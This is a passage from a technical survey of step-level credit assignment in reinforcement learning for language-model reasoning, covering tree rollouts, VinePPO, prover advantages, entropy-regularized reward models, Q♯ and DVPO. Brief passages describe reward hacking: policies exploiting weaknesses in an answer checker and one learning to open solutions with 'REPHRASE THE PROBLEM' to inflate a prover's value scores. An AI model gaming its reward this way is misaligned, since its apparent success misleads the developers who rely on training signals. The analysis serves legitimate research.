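Training used limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The lead over GRPO nearly disappears when the token limit is generous, so the policy seems to have mostly learned to reach answers in fewer tokens.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts new branches at the tokens where the policy is least certain. This yields 30 solutions per problem for about as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones. A step's value is the share of correct answers among all the solutions that pass through it. Its reward is its value minus the average over all solutions, plus its value minus that of its parent step. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, TreeRL averaged 44.5 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 41.6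 for training on independent solutions. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the lead was 1.3 points. TreeRL also used more computation for the updates, because it trained on 30 solutions per problem and the comparison method trained on 16.

In *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), TreeRL hardly outperformed GRPO. Over six mathematics benchmarks, TreeRL averaged 55.1 per cent and GRPO 55.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 66.9 and 66.3 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's own method, AttnRL, averaged 57.2 with the smaller model and 68.7 with the larger. It branches at early steps to which the model pays a lot of attention later in the solution. Better branching may account for only part of the gain, because AttnRL also skips many easy problems and adjusts the batch size so that enough solutions have non-zero advantages.

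Similar trees work for agents that act over several turns. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) passes the outcomes of finished attempts back to each branching point and compares the branches that start there.

The variant that needs the least computation cuts each solution only once. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) keep the first 90 per cent of the reasoning, let the policy finish it eight times and use the average outcome as the reward for the whole solution. This roughly doubles the computation for generating text. On AIME 2026, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model reached 95.4 per cent, compared with 91.5 for GRPO, and a Qwen model of the same size reached 90.0, compared with 89.0. With only two continuations, the Nemotron model reached 94.6. The size of these gains is uncertain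 because the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the reported checkpoints were chosen by their AIME scores. The method replaces a noisy outcome with a value estimated from the current policy, but it doesn't show which step helped.

### Values still age between updates

VinePPO's estimates are exactly current only for the first update on a batch. With 512 solutions, mini-batches of 64 and two passes through the data, each batch is used for sixteen updates, all with the same advantages. By the last update, the estimates come from a policy fifteen updates old. PPO's ratio ρ accounts for changes in the probabilities of the tokens in the solution, but PPO doesn't adjust the values for changes in how the policy would complete a partial solution. Clipping keeps the policy changes small, and the next iteration starts with new estimates, so the staleness can't build up over hundreds of updates as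 it can with a frozen PRM.

Some faster successors to VinePPO use older estimates. SPO-tree generates 216 solutions per problem, and training on all of them at once could make the policy overfit to that problem. Guo and colleagues therefore spread them over eight iterations. They report that the clipped fraction was only about 0.1 and conclude that the older solutions did no harm. But this fraction reflects how much token probabilities changed and doesn't show how much the values changed.

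AttnRL saves a round of generation by having the policy generate the first solutions for the next batch alongside the rollouts for the present one. By the time those solutions are evaluated, the policy has been updated once, so the values are current but the prefixes come from a policy one training step older.

### Where current rollouts don't help

The checker looks only at a rollout's final answer, so VinePPO can still reward a wrong step that leads to the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. Sullivan and Koller describe rollout-based methods such as VinePPO and TreeRL as less prone to reward hacking than learned PRMs. These methods have no learned score for the policy to exploit, but it can still exploit any weakness in the checker.

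VinePPO handles lucky guesses well. Qian and colleagues cut off correct solutions after 90 per cent of the reasoning and had the policy finish them again. For short solutions to hard problems, only about 74 per cent of the new endings were correct, which suggests that many of the original answers were partly guesswork. If the value just before the final step is 0.74, VinePPO gives that step an advantage of +0.26 when the answer is right and −0.74 when it is wrong. Over many attempts these average to zero, so the guess gets no net credit, and the earlier steps get credit only for raising the chance of success to 0.74.

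When every rollout fails, all the estimates are zero and so are the advantages. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this case with a puzzle. Ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a centre, and the model has to give the path to a particular endpoint. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never found the correct path, and VinePPO made no progress, even with more rollouts per prefix and about five times as much training time as GRPO. On an easier version with three paths of three nodes, which the model solved about 20 per cent of the time before training, VinePPO learned the task in fewer iterations than GRPO.

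Adding easier puzzles to the training data solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The model could solve the hard puzzle after ordinary reinforcement learning on an equal mix of that puzzle and an easier one with five paths of five nodes. The choice of easier puzzle mattered because the model learned to try two paths and stop when the easier puzzle had only two, and learned to look up the answer without searching when the paths had only two nodes.

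Prakash and Buvanesh also tried taking step advantages from another policy, as Setlur and colleagues propose. They used two models that already solved the hard puzzle about 65 and 85 per cent of the time. The advantages from these models were non-zero about half of the time or more, but the policy being trained still never learned the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the other models were too unlike this policy for their advantages to help it.

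## Can rollouts from a fixed policy still give the right training signal?

Setlur and colleagues proposed using step advantages taken from other models and report large gains, but Prakash and Buvanesh had no success with the idea. Setlur and colleagues' method scores steps using rollouts from one fixed policy while the policy being trained changes. Old rollouts can also be the right ones when training penalises the policy for moving away from the one that generated them. A third approach, DVPO, trains a value model on preference data and freezes it.

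### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues call the second policy the prover, written μ, and train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict the prover's advantage for each step. The policy π then trains with the weight

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the step's value under the current policy. During training, the outcome reward is used in its place. The weight α sets how much the prover counts.

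The current policy's own advantage would add nothing here. Q^π(s, a) is V^π(s) + A^π(s, a), and V^π(s) drops out of the expected update because it depends only on the prefix. With μ = π the expected update is therefore

(1 + α) · E( Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · A^π(s_t, a_t) )

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a larger step size. Estimating the current advantages by rollouts can still make the update less noisy, which is probably how VinePPO beat PPO. Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO as the special case μ = π and expect smaller gains from it than from a well-chosen prover.

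A different prover changes the direction of the update. Each step gets credit only for its own change in the prover's value, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, and the update has the one-step bias of any outdated value. The hope is that this bias leads the policy to solutions it would rarely find alone. A prover can reward a good opening even if the policy made a mistake later, whereas an outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution.

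In one of their examples, the problem is to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The policy sometimes doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which gives x = 1. At other times it wrongly claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. It rarely finishes correctly after either step, so the values estimated from its own rollouts are nearly the same for both. A suitable prover succeeds after the first step and fails after the second.

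### Neither too strong nor too weak

A very strong prover would notice the false equation, start again and succeed, so both steps would get an advantage of zero. Both would also get zero with a very weak prover, because it would fail after either step.

Using a strong prover's values instead of its advantages harms training. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the policy learned to open its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could still solve the problem after this step, so the step had a high value, although its advantage would have been about zero.

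One family of provers hands in the best of K tries by the policy. Hard labels from eight rollouts already describe such a prover, with K = 8. The table shows how far apart such provers place two steps:

| Prover | Policy's values are 0.05 and 0.15 | Policy's values are 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (K = 1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Best of 32 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

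Giving a prover more tries makes it easier to tell good steps from bad ones on a hard problem, up to a point, but harder on an easy problem. Setlur and colleagues compared provers in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the best scores. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. They also used Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as provers for one another. The 27-billion model improved more with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself as prover, so a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps.

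They call a prover complementary if its advantages A^μ separate the steps the policy writes more strongly than the policy's own advantages A^π do, without ranking those steps too differently. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update. The bound has two terms, the variance of A^μ over the policy's steps and the average product of A^μ and A^π.

The variance term is doubtful. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each step by exp(η(Q^π + αA^μ)) and rescales, with a small η. Kakade and Langford's lemma then gives an improvement of roughly

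η · E( Σ_t [ A^π(s_t, a_t)² + α · A^μ(s_t, a_t) · A^π(s_t, a_t) ] )

The variance of A^μ doesn't appear in it. The term in the published proof seems to come from a lost minus sign.

A simple case is also evidence against the theorem. If the policy succeeds from an opening once in a million tries and a prover succeeds from it half the time, the prover's advantages vary a lot and the update makes the opening more common. But the policy still almost never finishes the solution, so its success rate hardly changes. The prover can help only later, after the policy has seen the opening often enough to learn the rest. Because any benefit from a complementary prover may take many updates to appear, the evidence for using one has to come from whole training runs.

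### Results with fixed provers

Setlur and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task in which the policy must write a hidden five-number sequence somewhere in ten tokens and gets a reward only for the whole sequence. The prover's strength is a number that sets how strongly it favours the correct next item. The policy started out imitating a model of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100 per cent accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Each value was estimated from more than 100 rollouts, so lower noise can't explain much of this gain. The prover stayed fixed throughout training, although the policy ended up far stronger.

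They then trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. They trained the PAVs on over 300,000 prefixes, with 20 rollouts per prefix. Their headline figures are an accuracy gain of more than 6 per cent and five to six times better sample efficiency than with outcome rewards alone. In the detailed results, the accuracy gain is above 7 per cent for both models, and the version that Setlur and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 gives the sample efficiency as six times better. The chance of at least one right answer in N samples was also more than 7 per cent higher for every N up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the policy trained on outcomes alone did worse than the supervised model that both runs started from.

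### Does a fixed prover stay complementary?

The provers in these runs were the supervised 2-billion and 9-billion models. The policy became stronger than both within a few updates, yet the frozen PAVs kept helping through runs of 10,000 iterations for the smaller policy and 5,000 for the larger. The 2-billion prover worked best for both policies. These results are good evidence that labels from an outdated policy can support a long run.

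It is less clear why they did. The best prover for the 2-billion-parameter policy was almost the policy's own starting point, since reinforcement learning began from the same supervised model after one more round of fine-tuning on correct solutions. At first, the prover's advantages must have been close to the policy's own, and by the argument above, using such advantages can only reduce noise. The two sets of advantages became distinct only as training changed the policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from reduced noise, as in VinePPO. A run using the current policy's advantages would have shown how much, but the language-model experiments don't include one.

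Setlur and colleagues could not run experiments in which the prover is updated during training. They believe updating would only amplify the benefits, but say it is unclear how to choose good provers for a sequence of policies. Updating could also remove the benefit, because a prover that follows the policy too closely becomes the same as the policy.

A fixed prover may also stop being useful as the policy changes. In the example of the sum with steps A and B, outdated advantages made the update favour the worse step once their weight α was above 0.83. Setlur and colleagues chose α on validation data and used 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. At α = 3, a difference of 0.10 in the prover's advantages in favour of the worse step outweighs a true disadvantage of up to 0.30.

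Training went well with such large weights, which suggests that the prover and the policy seldom disagreed strongly on the steps that mattered. A direct test would be to take a later checkpoint, run rollouts from both the prover and the policy, and estimate the average product of their advantages on the steps the policy writes at that checkpoint. If the average were clearly negative, the prover would need replacing.

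### When the penalty makes old rollouts the right ones

The second case changes what counts as the right value. Suppose training penalises KL divergence from the labelling policy itself, so that from a prefix s it maximises

E_π(R) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where R is the outcome reward, β is the weight of the penalty and the KL divergence covers whole completions of s. Define a policy π* that reweights the labelling policy's completions y by their outcomes:

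π*(y|s) = π0(y|s) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π0( e^(R/β) )

Solving this for π0 and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π(R) − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The last KL divergence is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and the best attainable value is β ln Z. If the labelling policy succeeds from s with probability p, then Z = p·e^(1/β) + (1 − p), and

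V*(s) = β ln( 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1) )

The only unknown is p, which a soft label estimates. The current policy doesn't appear in the formula, so labels collected beforehand stay valid throughout training.

| Success rate of π0 (p) | V* for β = 1 | V* for β = 0.1 | Success rate of π* for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.957 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.77 | above 0.999 |
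| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | above 0.999 |

V* is the success rate of π* minus the KL penalty. From a prefix with p = 0.01, π* almost always succeeds, but its completions have a KL divergence of 4.56 nats from the labelling policy's, so the penalty is 0.46 at β = 0.1.

For steps A and B, the old labels of 0.60 and 0.30 give V* = 0.95 and 0.88. A still ranks higher, even though the current policy now does better after B, because π* would succeed almost every time after either step and A requires a smaller departure from π0. The formula compares the steps as they would be at the end of ideal training, which a real network may never reach. If the network's arithmetic can't improve enough to make A reliable, the formula will keep pushing it towards the wrong step.

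Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, label steps with this formula. They also point out that the same value follows from the completions of π*, through a different formula:

V*(s) = −β ln E_π*( e^(−R/β) )

Anyone who relabels with newer policies has to move gradually from the first formula to the second, because using fresh rollouts in the first would make the labels worse. For example, π* succeeds 99.6 per cent of the time from the prefix with p = 0.01, and putting this rate into the first formula gives 1.00 instead of 0.54.

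### Rare successes are hard to see

The formula gives great weight to small probabilities, which eight rollouts can barely detect. A prefix with p = 0.01 gets a label of 0 about 92 per cent of the time, and the estimate of V* is then also 0. A single success makes the label 0.125 and the estimate 0.79. The true V* is 0.54, but the estimates average only 0.06. A soft label is an unbiased estimate of p, but the logarithm makes the estimate of V* too low on average. A developer would need about 300 rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from this prefix.

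Zhang and colleagues used 16 completions per step, which still miss such a prefix 85 per cent of the time. They labelled about 1.5 million steps for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, then had each model write 16 solutions per problem and fine-tuned it on the ones its PRM preferred. On MATH, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 28.6 to 32.8 per cent, compared with 32.0 using hard labels and 30.1 using soft ones. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 44.2 per cent, compared with 43.6 using hard labels and 43.2 using soft ones.

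These gains are weak evidence about the effect of outdated labels, because the starting policy wrote all the solutions that the PRMs ranked. The formula alone can't explain the gains either. V* rises with p, as do the averages of soft and hard labels. In their evaluations, Zhang and colleagues choose among solutions by comparing the lowest step score in each. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change which solution wins, so three PRMs that had learned their labels perfectly would have made the same choices. The differences must come from how well a model can learn each kind of label from noisy data.

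### Steering and training with the formula

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the bias by learning the success rate first and applying the formula afterwards. A model fitted to many rollouts can pool evidence from similar prefixes, so it may predict 0.01 where any single label would be 0 or 0.125. But the prediction has to be accurate in relative terms, because mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 shifts V* by as much as mistaking 0.3 for 0.6.

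Q♯ steers the language model without changing its parameters. It uses a value model with 1 billion parameters to multiply the probability of each possible next token by e^(V*/β). An earlier method, CD, uses the plain success rate p in place of V*. With right-or-wrong rewards, both methods rank tokens in the same order, but their multipliers differ greatly. CD exaggerates differences between tokens where the model already does well. At β = 0.1, a token that leads to p = 0.6 gets 20 times the multiplier of one that leads to p = 0.3 under CD, and twice the multiplier under Q♯. Where the model nearly always fails, CD hardly separates tokens. A token that leads to p = 0.01 gets only 1.09 times the multiplier of one that leads to p = 0.001, compared with 9.6 times under Q♯.

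The results fit this. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 43.9 per cent of problems unaided, 45.3 per cent with CD and 46.7 per cent with Q♯. The KL divergence from the unaided model was 26.8 for CD and 8.7 for Q♯. The small value model also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues note that their target stays fixed throughout training, while the values a PPO critic has to learn keep changing. They still collect new data by having the steered model begin a solution and the original model take over at a random point to finish it. The steered model therefore writes the prefixes, but the labels still come from the original policy. They criticise the entropy-regularised PRM for learning only from text by the starting policy, since its accuracy on other text is uncertain. A second round of data collection raised validation accuracy from 82.3 to 83.5 per cent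 on GSM8K and from 67.4 to 68.5 per cent on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also added data, so these gains of about one point are an upper estimate of what the new prefixes contributed.

On a path-finding puzzle like the one Prakash and Buvanesh used, the original model picked one of the paths at random and followed it to the end. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that changes the policy, never did better than this random choice, while Q♯ and CD, which use fixed labels from the original model, both came close to perfect accuracy. The original model's rollouts succeed after the right first node and fail after a wrong one, so its labels contain all the information needed to choose the right path.

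The formula can also train a policy directly. Rearranging the definition of π* for a complete solution y to a problem x gives

β ln( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) = R(y) − V*(x)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the whole solution. For a problem that π0 solves 30 per cent of the time, V* is 0.88 at β = 0.1. Training should make each correct solution 3.3 times as probable and each wrong one about 1/6,600 as probable. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) presents A*-PO, an algorithm that uses regression to fit the policy to an estimate of the optimal advantage. It needs no critic, clipping or group of solutions for each problem. In the paper's experiments, its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks matches or beats that of other methods, with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

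### The penalty has to be the right one

This approach fails if the trainer drops the penalty. As β approaches zero, V* approaches 1 for every prefix from which the labelling policy ever succeeds, so the formula no longer separates good steps from bad ones. The trainer then needs the current policy's advantage, so old labels again go out of date as the policy changes.

It also fails if the trainer resets the reference to a more recent policy, which allows the policy to move further. Suppose π0 succeeds from a prefix 1 per cent of the time and the new reference succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The correct V* at β = 0.1 then rises from 0.54 to 0.84, and detecting this change requires rollouts from the new reference. The same problem exists from the start if one model supplies the rollouts and another serves as the reference.

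Even a penalty that pulls the model towards the right policy may not optimize the objective in the derivation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO's usual penalty treats each token separately, so its gradient leaves out how an early token changes the text that follows and therefore the penalties on later tokens. Their correction adds those later penalties to each token's weight.

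GRPO also departs from the objective by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Yao and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong rewards, this multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is here the current policy's success rate on the problem. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.01, so the penalty is about five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder problem. This relative strength also changes as the policy learns. No single β in the formula for V* would therefore be right for all problems.

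### A value model trained once

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for freezing the value model. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), is for training on human preferences, where no program can check an answer. The usual pipeline trains a reward model on a fixed set of rated responses, then trains a PPO critic on the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues argue that training the critic adds no new information about what people prefer, so one might as well train a value model directly on the ratings and freeze it.

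The ratings contain all the evidence about preferences, but the value of an unfinished response also depends on how the policy will finish it, and a critic learns about that from the policy's new responses. The formal version of the argument assumes that the frozen model stays within a fixed error of the current policy's values, which is the point in dispute. A further argument is that a response earns the same reward whichever policy wrote it, but this holds only for complete responses.

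DVPO's value model receives both the prefix and a sample of question-and-answer pairs that show how the policy behaves, so its output could in principle change with the policy while its parameters stay fixed. Yet Huang and colleagues also describe the trained model as "policy-agnostic" and count this as a strength. DVPO uses the predicted value of each token as that token's advantage in PPO. Because no new reward enters the update, prediction errors that differ between possible next tokens bias it.

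The results are good all the same. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, and the scores after training were:

| Starting model | Before | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |

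DVPO also used 30 to 40 per cent less GPU memory and 30 to 45 per cent less training time. With Llama-3-8B, the frozen model agreed with the ratings on 68.1 per cent of held-out response pairs, while the PPO critic agreed on 60.6 per cent. This comparison used complete responses, where staleness is zero, so it doesn't show which model better predicts the current policy's values midway through a response.

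The setting was also an easy test for fixed guidance, because reinforcement learning used only 10,000 prompts and training for chat probably changes style and helpfulness more than it changes whether the model can complete a line of reasoning. In mathematics, a policy that learns one formula can go from failing to succeeding after the same prefix. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail in highly non-stationary settings, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data.

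The V0 paper's objection concerns such prefixes. Its two models began the complex-number problem almost identically, but only the larger one could finish it. Suppose their chances of success were 0.9 and 0.2. A value model that infers ability from the opening has to give both nearly the same score, and a score of 0.55 would be wrong by 0.35 for each. The sample of other answers might help DVPO tell the two models apart, but only if it happens to reveal the relevant skill. The same problem can arise between two checkpoints of one policy, when training improves how it finishes a solution without changing how it begins.
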